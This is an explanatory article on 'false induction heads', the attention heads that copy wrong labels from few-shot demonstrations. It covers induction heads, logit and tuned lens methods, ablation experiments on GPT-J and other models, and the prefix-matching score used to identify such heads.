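# False induction heads: attention heads that copy incorrect labels from earlier examples in a prompt

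## Few-shot prompting, attention heads and induction heads

A false induction head is an attention head that copies wrong answers from the examples in a language model's prompt. *Attention heads* are the components of the model that move information from one position in a text to another. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) introduced the term in *Overthinking the Truth* for a small set of these heads. Language models are useful largely because they imitate their prompts, but they also imitate mistakes. For example, a code-writing model is more likely to produce vulnerable code if its prompt contains vulnerable code. Halawi and colleagues conjectured that in such cases the model often has the right answer available internally but outputs the wrong one, and they searched for the components responsible.

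The proposal of false induction heads extends earlier work at the AI company Anthropic on *induction heads*, which continue a pattern by copying whatever followed it earlier in the text. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained neural network.

### Few-shot prompts with correct and permuted labels

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Few-shot prompting uses these probabilities to perform a task without changing the model's weights. The user writes several *demonstrations*, each an input followed by its label, and then a *query*, an input whose label is missing. Anything the model learns about the task at this stage comes from the prompt. Given an instruction u, k demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (x_k, y_k) and a query x, the model assigns each label y the probability p(y | u, x₁, y₁, …,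 x_k, y_k, x).

Halawi and colleagues used fourteen standard text-classification datasets and one toy task, which they called Unnatural. In the toy task the inputs are names of objects and the labels are "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal". A short prompt in that format might read:

```
tomato: plant/vegetable
hockey: sport
horse: animal
garlic: plant/vegetable
tennis: sport
beet:
```

The right continuation is "plant/vegetable". Here is the same prompt with *permuted labels*:

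```
tomato: sport
hockey: animal
horse: plant/vegetable
garlic: sport
tennis: animal
beet:
```

Every label is now false, but the errors are consistent because they all come from one rotation of the three classes. Every vegetable is labeled "sport" and every sport "animal". For beets, a model should still answer "plant/vegetable" if it goes by what beets are, but "sport" if it goes by the prompt.

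Because the false labels are consistent, an experimenter can test whether a model loses accuracy by copying them or by getting confused and guessing. With three or more labels, a copying model picks "sport" for "beet", whereas a confused one should pick "animal" about as often as "sport". With two labels, there is only one wrong answer, so the test can't distinguish copying from guessing.

### What a transformer computes

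The models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a *residual stream*. Each token position has a running vector, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. The stream itself does no processing. Whatever a layer writes there remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

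Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network), which transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an *unembedding matrix*, which gives one number, a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits, so a component that adds 3 to the logits of both "sport" and "animal" doesn't change how strongly the model favors one label over the other.

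The attention head computes its output in a few steps. For example, the model has to produce a label at the colon after "beet". Let x_j be the residual-stream vector at position j.

1. The head computes a *query* vector from the colon's position, q = W_Q x, and a *key* vector for each position up to and including that one, k_j = W_K x_j. The dot product of q with k_j scores how well position j matches what the query encodes.
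2. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_j that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 at three positions would become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. The head computes a *value* vector for each position, v_j = W_V x_j, and takes the weighted sum r = Σ A_j v_j.
4. It multiplies this by an *output* matrix and adds the result, W_O r, to the residual stream at the colon.

The matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are fixed after training and differ from head to head. Elhage and colleagues stressed that they do two separable jobs. W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what information it takes and how that information affects the head's output. A head can therefore attend strongly to the word "sport" in a false demonstration without making "sport" any more probable, since it may be moving other information about that position.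 This makes an attention pattern alone weak evidence that a head copies anything.

Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that the heads in a layer operate in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. It therefore makes sense to single out one head's term in the sum and ask what the model would do without it.

### Reading and altering intermediate states

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, gives a model's provisional prediction partway through its layers. Let h_L be the residual-stream vector at the final position after the last of L layers. The model's actual output is

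logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h_L),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm a rescaling step that precedes it. The logit lens puts the vector from an earlier layer ℓ in its place:

logits_ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ).

The result is what the model would have predicted if the layers after ℓ had contributed nothing. Researchers can apply the same operation to one head's output alone to estimate which tokens that head makes more or less likely.

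An alternative to the logit lens is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to extract the right answer from the intermediate vector. Halawi and colleagues preferred the logit lens because a trained classifier can often find an answer in a vector with thousands of dimensions even if the model never uses that answer. The logit lens finds an answer only along directions from which the model later decodes its output.

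However, the lens can miss information that an early layer stores in a different form from the one the final matrix decodes. The readout then looks like nonsense. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), including Halawi and Steinhardt, found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, and they trained a translation step for each layer to compensate. *Overthinking the Truth* uses neither model, so this failure does not directly undercut its results, but a poor logit-lens reading at an early layer does not prove that the layer lacks the answer.

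The logit lens is only an observational tool, so researchers intervene on a component to find out whether it causes a behaviour. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the model run as usual. *Zero ablation* replaces the component's output with zeros, and *mean ablation* replaces it with its average over many inputs. The choice can matter a good deal because some heads have outputs that are far from zero on average, and later layers have adapted to that during training. Zeroing such a head puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which may hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Halawi and colleagues used zero ablation and listed this as a limitation of their experiments.

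*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as the correct and permuted versions above. They save one head's output from the permuted run and insert it at the same point in the correct run. If the prediction then moves halfway from "plant/vegetable" to "sport", changing that head's output alone accounts for roughly half of the difference between the two predictions. Because the inserted activation comes from a real run, patching is less likely than zeroing to put the model in an unnatural state.

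### How an induction head works

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in very small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, these heads predict B after the next A. The literature writes this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again, with each word treated as one token for simplicity. Applying the rule takes two attention heads in different layers.

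- At the position of "Dursley", a *previous-token head* in the earlier layer attends one step back and writes a trace of "Mrs" into the residual stream. That position now holds both its own identity and a record of what came before it.
- At the second "Mrs", the induction head in the later layer forms its query from the current token. Its keys pick up the record of the preceding token, so the position that matches is "Dursley", the one marked as coming after "Mrs".
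- The induction head's value and output steps carry over the identity of the token at that position, and the logit of "Dursley" rises.

A single attention layer cannot do this. A head's score for a position depends only on the vectors at the two positions, so unless an earlier head has written the preceding word into the vector at "Dursley", that vector doesn't show which word came before it. Consistent with this, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found no induction heads in one-layer models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They then changed the architecture to mix each token's key with the preceding token's key, which supplies the previous-token head's contribution without an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text.

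The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, but it includes no check on whether B is the right continuation this time. Olsson and colleagues found a small example when they examined how their models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* changed as induction heads formed during training. The models became better at completing "Dursley" on its later appearances but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". Copying from context helps on average but fails when the context is misleading, and false demonstrations make it misleading systematically.

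### Two definitions of an induction head

The account above is a *mechanistic* definition, in which an induction head is the later half of a particular two-head circuit. Researchers can confirm it in small attention-only models by reading the weights, but it is a simplification even there. Alongside their own results, Olsson and colleagues published a replication in two-layer models by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory. Scherlis replaced each head's real attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the model's accuracy survived. For the previous-token head, attention to exactly the preceding token recovered 99% of the contribution. For the induction head, attention to exact [A][B] … [A] matches and to the first token of the text recovered only about 65%, and allowing for matches on two preceding tokens added another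 10%, which left about a quarter unexplained.

In larger models, with MLPs and dozens of layers, Olsson and colleagues could not trace the circuit, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated it, and scored each head on two properties. *Prefix matching* means that the head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. *Copying* means that the head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. A head that does both is an induction head, whatever circuit produces the behaviour. The tokens are random so that repetition is the only pattern the model can use. The scores form a continuum, although Olsson and colleagues reported a clear group of heads well above chance.

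The two definitions are easy to confuse, but evidence that a head meets one does not show that it meets the other. A high score on random tokens does not establish that a head in a large model uses the two-step circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, based on the numerical encoding of token positions. The score also does not capture everything a head does on ordinary text, where there is far more to match on than exact repetition. Halawi and colleagues also take the behavioural approach, identifying false induction heads by where they attend and which tokens they promote.

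### Heads that match by similarity

In the permuted prompt above, "beet" appears only once, so a head that requires an exact earlier occurrence would have nothing to copy. Literal induction therefore cannot explain why a model answers "sport". The explanation requires a head that treats "tomato" and "garlic" as similar enough to "beet" to copy their labels.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models follow a looser rule, [A′][B′] … [A] → [B], where A′ resembles A and B′ resembles B in the model's internal representation. They compared this to a nearest-neighbour method, which handles a new case by finding the most similar old one. Their evidence came from individual heads in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. As the model produced a sentence in German, one head that helped with translation attended to the English and French words that corresponded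 to the next German word, following the changes in word order.

Another head bears more directly on false demonstrations. Olsson and colleagues generated lines of text from four templates and gave each template an arbitrary number: a month and an animal took the label 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, a colour and a fruit 3. A sequence in this format looks as follows:

```
March lion: 0
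purple kiwi: 3
April grape: 1
gray snake: 2
June frog:
```

The last line should get a 0, because "June frog" belongs to the same category as "March lion", though they share no words. At the colons, the head placed about 65% of its attention on labels from the correct category. With four equally common categories, a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels would place about 25% there. The head often gave little attention to lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to a different category. At "January bird", for instance, it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird". The head also comfortably met the behavioural definition, with a prefix-matching score of 0.94 on random tokens, higher than the 0.75 of a head that Olsson and colleagues chose as their example of literal copying.

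This is effectively few-shot classification, and Halawi and colleagues would later look for the same structure, in which a head matches inputs by category and copies the label exactly. The difference is that the digits 0 to 3 have no meaning of their own, so a model can only get them from the context, and a head that copies them helps it answer correctly. If the labels are instead meaningful words attached to the wrong categories, the same operation produces an error that the model could have avoided by ignoring the demonstrations.

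Still, this is one head on one synthetic task, chosen because it behaved interestingly. Olsson and colleagues rated examples like this as showing only plausibility.

### How strong the evidence was

The broader thesis of "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" was that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning*, the improvement in a model's predictions as it has more text to go on. The researchers measured this improvement as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, and tracked it in 34 transformers over the course of training. In every model with more than one layer, it rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of log-probability) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed during the same period.

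For small models, Olsson et al. had evidence beyond this coincidence in time. They ablated single heads more than 50,000 times and found that almost all in-context learning in attention-only models depended on induction heads. They considered this strong causal evidence. For small models with MLPs, they were confident that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but less confident that these heads account for most of it.

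Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on large models because of the cost. Their evidence for those models is mostly correlational, measured at only 14 or 15 points in training. They also raised a serious alternative, that the abrupt change may happen when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that change, and other combinations of heads might account for much of in-context learning in larger models. I would give the extrapolation from small models to large ones no more weight than they did.

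In-context learning, as they use the term, also covers much more than a model's tendency to copy labels from demonstrations.

Olsson and colleagues described a well-supported mechanism in small models and a suggestive example in a large one, but they did not test whether category-matching heads change a large model's answers. In their 24- and 40-layer models, most induction heads form in the first half of the network. Halawi and colleagues, by contrast, hypothesize that a few attention heads in later layers attend to the false labels of earlier demonstrations that resemble the query, and make the model more likely to output those labels.

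## Where in the network false demonstrations take effect

Before searching for individual heads, Halawi and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses to false demonstrations and at which layers the loss appears. The layer-by-layer measurements suggest that the loss arises in the later layers, and an ablation indicates that the attention heads there contribute more to it than the MLPs do. Both results are clearest in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and considerably weaker in some of the other models.

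### The contrast experiment

The experiment compares prompts with correct labels and prompts with permuted labels. For each model and dataset, Halawi and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts, each with new demonstrations and a new permutation, and varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 40. They used at most 20 for GPT2-XL because its context window is shorter.

The fourteen datasets cover sentiment (film reviews in SST-2, lines of poetry, financial news), hate speech and opinions in social media posts, paraphrase (whether two sentences mean the same thing), entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), and the topics of articles and questions. Six of them have two labels, and the largest, DBpedia, has fourteen. The researchers tested eight pretrained models: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, Llama2-7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They also tested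 versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX that had been instruction-tuned by other developers. All eleven are open models from 2023 or earlier.

Halawi and colleagues scored the models by *calibrated accuracy*, because a model's raw answers can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled "True" or "False", they found that one model tended to prefer "True" whatever the input. If such a model always answers "True", its raw accuracy is about 50%, even if it gives "True" a noticeably higher probability when that label is correct. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced a correction for such biases, which raised the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter model on the news dataset AGNews from 50.8% to 72.7% with eight demonstrations.

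The contrast experiment's version of calibrated accuracy uses a threshold. On a two-label dataset, the model gets an input right if it gives the correct label a higher probability than that label's median over the dataset. If the median probability of "True" is 0.7, an input whose correct label is "True" counts as right at 0.8 and wrong at 0.6, although the raw answer might be "True" both times. With m labels, the threshold is the (m − 1)/m quantile, so guessing scores 1/m. Calibrated accuracy therefore measures how well a model's probabilities separate the classes, and it can differ from the share of correct answers a user would see.

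### Copying or confusion

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy gap was 28 percentage points. Halawi and colleagues also tried two milder kinds of false prompt. Choosing every label at random produced a gap of 15 points, and permuting only half of the labels produced a gap of 12 points. The gap tended to grow with the number of demonstrations. When the researchers raised the share of false labels in steps, accuracy fell smoothly from its level with correct labels to its level with false ones.

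GPT-J's average accuracy with permuted labels was 37.4%. Guessing would average about 37% across the fourteen datasets, given the number of labels in each, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish guessing from following the permuted labels. The researchers therefore calculated a *permuted score* on the nine datasets with more than two labels, including Unnatural. This score is how often GPT-J chose the label that the permutation assigns to the query's class, divided by the rate expected from guessing. It rose steadily and reached twice its initial value after 40 demonstrations.

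GPT-J chose the permuted label more often than the other labels, which is good evidence of copying. The doubling alone is not conclusive, because a model that starts out accurate and then becomes confused would make more mistakes of every kind, including choosing the permuted label.

A newer model gives a more mixed picture. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations with permuted labels. Its average accuracy over eight datasets was 52.8%, against 79.3% with correct labels, and on SST-2 it fell from 92.5% to 47.4%. Three of the datasets have more than two labels, which makes it possible to compare the kinds of error:

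| Dataset | Correct label | Permuted label | Each remaining label, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (3 labels) | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| SNLI (3 labels) | 53.9% | 23.8% | 22.3% |
| AG News (4 labels) | 43.9% | 20.8% | 17.7% |

The last column is calculated from the other two by subtraction. A clear preference for the permuted label appears only on MNLI. Eight demonstrations are far fewer than 40, and some classes are easier to mix up than others, so small differences between wrong labels mean little. Still, a large drop in accuracy under permuted labels does not establish that a model is copying them.

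### Why random labels often seemed harmless

A year earlier, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had found evidence that the labels in demonstrations hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, they tested six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. With 16 demonstrations, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models still did much better with randomly labeled demonstrations than with none. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how the text is laid out.

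Much of the contrast with the 28-point gap comes from the choice of false labels. Random labels are partly right (about half, if there are two classes) and contain no consistent error for a model to copy. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J's classification performance dropped by nearly 10%, which Halawi and colleagues cite as agreeing with their own result. The other models Min and colleagues tested this way lost much less.

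*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Mamba2 and Zamba2, two models with a little over a billion parameters. Both did only marginally better with correct labels than with random ones, but much worse when every label was wrong. Mamba2 has no conventional attention heads and instead carries earlier text forward in a running summary. A model can therefore be vulnerable to false demonstrations without the mechanism that Halawi and colleagues propose for transformers.

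The scoring method also affects how sensitive a model is to false labels. For classification, Min and colleagues varied the number of correct labels using the "channel" method, which scores each label by how probable the input is given that label. Halawi and colleagues used the more common method, which scores each label by how probable it is given the input. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a direct reply to Min and colleagues, compared the two and found that the channel method makes a model less sensitive to false labels.

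*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* measured sensitivity by fitting a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. With the usual method, averaged over 17 datasets, accuracy fell by up to 0.309 points for each percentage-point drop in correct labels. That amounts to about 31 points between all-correct and all-false labels, close to the gap that Halawi and colleagues later found. Sensitivity on individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, on a dataset of hate speech. The models could hardly do most of the tasks with the lowest sensitivity, so they had little accuracy to lose. Calibration reduced sensitivity, so the calibrated scores of Halawi and colleagues are unlikely to exaggerate the gap.

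Larger models are also better at following flipped labels that contradict the ordinary meaning of the words, according to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). When every label was flipped, the GPT-3 models in that comparison fell to chance accuracy but not clearly below it, whereas a model that had fully adopted the flipped labels would have scored 0%. Min and colleagues were therefore right about random labels in most of their settings, but their result does not extend to consistent errors in every model.

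### Accuracy at each layer

Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer to find where false labels start to affect predictions, and computed the calibrated accuracy of each layer's prediction. In GPT-J, accuracy in the early layers is about the same whether the demonstrations have correct labels or false, permuted ones. Accuracy then diverges sharply, tending to keep rising with correct labels but declining in the layers closer to the output with permuted ones.

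The researchers defined the *critical layer* as the layer at which the accuracy gap first reaches half of its final value. In GPT-J, this happens between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Tasks as different as sentiment and topic classification have nearly the same critical layer, as one would expect if the same components were responsible each time. The critical layer is layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, layers 13 to 17 in Llama2-7B and layers 10 to 13 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX. Having a critical layer doesn't show that the change is abrupt, because a gap that grew gradually would also reach half of its final value at some layer.

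The decline after the critical layer means that a middle layer can give a better answer than the full model. Halawi and colleagues called this *overthinking*, a term from earlier research on stopping a network early to save computation. For each model, they compared one middle layer with the final one on 16 datasets, including Unnatural and a variant of SST-2 with the letters A and B as labels.

| Model | Middle layer | Datasets on which it beat the final layer, of 16 |
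|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 27 | 14 |
| GPT2-XL | 36 | 13 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 17 | 13 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 13 | 12 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-tuned | 7 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 14 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, instruction-tuned | 32 | 11 |

Halawi and colleagues inferred that neither size nor instruction tuning makes much difference to overthinking. They also argued that undertraining does not cause it, because Llama2-7B, which they describe as better trained for its size than the other models, overthinks on every dataset. Random and half-correct labels gave similar results. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found a steeper version of the same rise and fall in Llama-3.2-1B when all the demonstrations had the same wrong label.

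The lower rows of the table are weaker evidence than the upper ones. If the middle and final layers were equally good, a count of 11 or more out of 16 would occur about one time in ten, even if the middle layer had been fixed in advance. The averages over the fourteen main datasets favour early exit in every model. But in Pythia-6.9B, the chosen layer comes before the critical layer, and the lens's predictions at that depth may be little better than guesses. Its advantage over the final layer could therefore mean only that the final layer does worse than guessing.

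Overthinking also occurs with correct demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improves accuracy on a majority of datasets in that case too, and they suggest that a language model's training objective may not fit few-shot classification perfectly. Some of the decline under permuted labels could therefore come from late processing unrelated to copying. This part is probably small in GPT-J, where stopping at layer 16 raises average accuracy by about 10 points with permuted labels but lowers it by 1.5 points with correct ones.

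### Prompt formats without the effect

The wording of the prompt also matters. Halawi and colleagues tried SST-2 in 15 formats. In ten, accuracy with permuted labels rose and then fell. Four did not show this pattern, and one was uninformative because accuracy was poor even with correct demonstrations.

The formats divide neatly by their labels. All ten that show the effect use "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad". The four that don't use "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or star ratings of 0 and 5. A format of the second kind might read:

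```
Review: Well rounded tribute.
Positive Review? Yes.
```

A possible explanation is that words such as "good" name the sentiment itself, so a middle layer that represents a review's sentiment already favours the right label. To answer "Yes", the model must also relate the sentiment to the question, which may happen only in later layers. The lens would then show no correct answer in the middle layers for later layers to override.

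This can't be the full explanation, because other datasets use the same kinds of label. MRPC, SICK and RTE have "True" and "False", and three datasets of social media posts have "yes" and "no". GPT-J's layer 16 still beat its final layer on at least five of these six. But the SST-2 result shows that changing the wording can remove overthinking within a single task, which makes it hard to claim that models generally form the right answer early.

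### How far to trust the logit lens

All of these layer-by-layer results depend on the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still lists the mismatch in format between middle and final layers as a critical limitation of the lens. The results are most doubtful for the early layers, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top predictions are mostly less frequent tokens, probably because the lens fails to decode those layers at all.

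*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average prediction differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the paper differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. Belrose and colleagues identified two causes. The logit lens leaves out the vector that later layers add, which may be far from zero on average, and the directions that carry information drift from layer to layer.

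Their *tuned lens* corrects for both:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

The matrix A_ℓ translates layer ℓ's format into that of the last layer, and the vector b_ℓ approximates the average contribution of the layers in between. Belrose and colleagues fitted both on ordinary text to bring the reading at each layer as close as possible to the model's final prediction. They used no task labels, so the lens can't learn to solve the classification task itself, as a probe might. They also checked that it relies on the same information as the model. At one middle layer of Pythia-410M, the directions whose removal most changed the lens's reading were mostly also those whose removal most changed the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

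Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to repeat the contrast experiment on BLOOM-560M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, for which the logit lens doesn't work. On the sentence-pair dataset SICK, accuracy with incorrect demonstrations peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in a fairly early layer of all three models, then fell to chance at the output. They report that for most models and tasks, some layer is more accurate than the final one. This result is more convincing because the tuned lens is trained to bring each layer's reading closer to the final prediction, which makes a layer that disagrees with it harder to find. The replication is not fully independent, because Halawi and Steinhardt co-authored it. The peak on SICK is also modest, since guessing among three labels would score 0.33.

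In an exploratory check on 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no sign that using a tuned lens significantly affected its layer-by-layer results. The check used different models and asked a different question from the 2023 experiments, so it is only weak evidence that their results would hold with a different lens.

The weaknesses of the logit lens affect some findings more than others. The evidence for overthinking is fairly robust to them, because a lens that reads middle layers badly should make their answers look less accurate than they are, yet those answers are still more accurate than the final ones. Calibration also helps, because it compares each label with its own median and so cancels any constant preference for one label word.

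The location of the critical layer is less certain. If the lens can't decode the early layers, accuracy there will be low with either kind of demonstration, and the two curves will look alike whatever the model has already taken from the prompt. Halawi and colleagues found that the gap emerges as the lens starts to give the label words more probability. The critical layer may therefore be where the effect of false labels becomes readable, which could be later than where it begins.

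### Removing late attention heads or late MLPs

To explain the critical layer, Halawi and colleagues proposed that a model represents whether a demonstration is correct only from about that depth onward. Late attention heads could then attend to the late-layer vectors of earlier demonstrations and copy the false information to the query. If so, removing the late attention heads should help about as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the late MLPs should do little.

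They tested this by zeroing every attention head after a certain layer, every MLP after it, or both. That layer was 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Demonstrations | Full model | Without late heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
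| GPT-J | correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT2-XL | correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

GPT-J fits the prediction very closely. Removing its late attention heads raises accuracy on permuted labels by 10 points, nearly as much as removing whole layers does, and barely changes accuracy on correct labels. Removing the late MLPs adds only half a point. GPT2-XL shows the same pattern, but the gain from removing the heads is 4 points, about twice the standard error of such a difference.

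In GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads doesn't improve accuracy on permuted labels, which goes from 45.2% to 44.4%, a difference well within the noise. Removing the late MLPs narrows the accuracy gap from 16.5 points to 12, but only because accuracy with correct demonstrations gets worse.

Halawi and colleagues concluded that late heads are more responsible for overthinking than MLPs are in cases where overthinking is most pronounced. The data support this for GPT-J and, more tentatively, for GPT2-XL. They neither support nor refute it for GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models. Removing all of that model's late layers gains less than a point, so there was hardly any overthinking after layer 32 that the heads could have caused. Layer 27 was the middle layer that beat the final one on 14 of 16 datasets, and starting the removal there might have given a different result.

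Even in GPT-J, the late heads account for less than half of the damage. Removing the late layers is the same as reading the model out at layer 16, where the gap between correct and permuted demonstrations is already 16 of the final 28 points. Any heads that produce this earlier part must be at or before layer 16, which the ablation left intact. The ablation also removes all the heads in twelve layers together, including many that may have nothing to do with demonstrations, so Halawi and colleagues had to examine where each head attends to find the ones that copy false labels.

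## How a false induction head is defined and identified

Halawi and colleagues require a false induction head to have three properties. It must be *label-attending*, meaning it concentrates its attention on the labels of earlier demonstrations; *class-sensitive*, meaning it attends specifically to labels that follow inputs of the query's class; and *label-promoting*, meaning it raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

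The researchers worked with the toy task Unnatural. They combined the two attention properties into one score, used it to pick five heads in GPT-J, and then checked whether those heads promote false labels.

### Attention to labels and attention to classes

Here is a permuted prompt in which each class appears twice:

```
tomato: sport
hockey: animal
horse: plant/vegetable
garlic: sport
tennis: animal
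rabbit: plant/vegetable
beet:
```

To answer "sport" by copying, the model has to move that word from the lines about tomatoes and garlic to the colon after "beet". Halawi and colleagues illustrate their definition with attention patterns from prompts of this type. A head that is label-attending but not class-sensitive attends to "sport", "animal" and "plant/vegetable" alike at the last colon. If it copied them, it would raise the scores of all three labels by about the same amount, which would not change which one the model favors.

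Other heads are class-sensitive but not label-attending. In the lines about vegetables, they attend to words other than the label, perhaps "tomato" and "garlic", so they can't copy the label. Only a head with both properties attends to "sport" in those lines.

A head that performs literal induction would probably be label-attending without being class-sensitive. The prompt ends with a colon, and a label follows every earlier colon, so a head that matches only the current token has six equally good matches.

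### The prefix-matching score

For a head h, a query x and m possible labels, the *prefix-matching score* on one prompt is

PM(h) = Σ_same A_h(y_i) − (1 / (m − 1)) · Σ_other A_h(y_i).

A_h(y_i) is the head's attention weight on the label of the i-th demonstration when the model labels the query. The first sum covers the demonstrations whose inputs belong to the same class as x, and the second covers all the others. Dividing the second sum by m − 1, the number of other classes, makes the two sums comparable.

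Suppose a head puts 0.30 of its attention on "sport" after "tomato" and 0.25 on "sport" after "garlic". It puts 0.05 on each "animal", and 0.03 and 0.02 on the two instances of "plant/vegetable". The remaining 0.30 goes to other parts of the prompt and isn't counted. The head's attention to "sport" totals 0.55 and its attention to the other labels totals 0.15, so its score is 0.55 − 0.15/2 = 0.475. A head that attended equally to all six labels would score 0.

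The table compares this head with some others, all with invented numbers.

| Attention pattern | On same-class labels | On other labels | Elsewhere | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on same-class labels | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| Equal on all labels | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| On the words "tomato" and "garlic" | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0 |
| On all labels, with a slight preference for the right class | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
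| Only on same-class labels, but weakly | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A high score requires both attention properties, as intended. Middling scores are ambiguous, since the last two heads behave quite differently but get the same score.

With three classes, the score can range from −0.5 to 1, but even a perfectly selective head may score well below 1 because attention weights must sum to one and many heads put surplus attention on the first token of the text. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied class-matching heads in the open model Qwen3-4B and found that the most selective ones put about 0.35 of their attention on that token. Such a head could score at most about 0.65.

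A score from a single prompt can also be misleading. Halawi and colleagues draw labels at random with equal probability, so three of a prompt's six demonstrations may happen to be vegetables. A head with an equal weight of 0.10 on every label would then score 0.30 − 0.30/2 = 0.15, even though it is not class-sensitive. The researchers average each head's score over many prompts, which removes most of this error.

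They computed the averages on prompts with permuted labels to separate heads that compare the query with earlier inputs from heads that compare it with the label words. For example, a head might ignore the earlier inputs and attend to "plant/vegetable" because the phrase describes beets. With correct labels, that phrase follows "tomato" and "garlic", so the head would get a high score. In the permuted prompt, it follows "horse" and "rabbit", so the score would be negative.

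### How the score differs from the ordinary one

The name "prefix matching" comes from Olsson and colleagues, who score ordinary induction heads differently. They take 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times, and average the attention from each token back to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. They count a match when the same token occurred before, whereas Halawi and colleagues count an input as a match if it belongs to the same category. The ordinary score also has no second term. Random text has no labels or layout that could attract attention for other reasons, but in a few-shot prompt a head may attend to every label because of the format.

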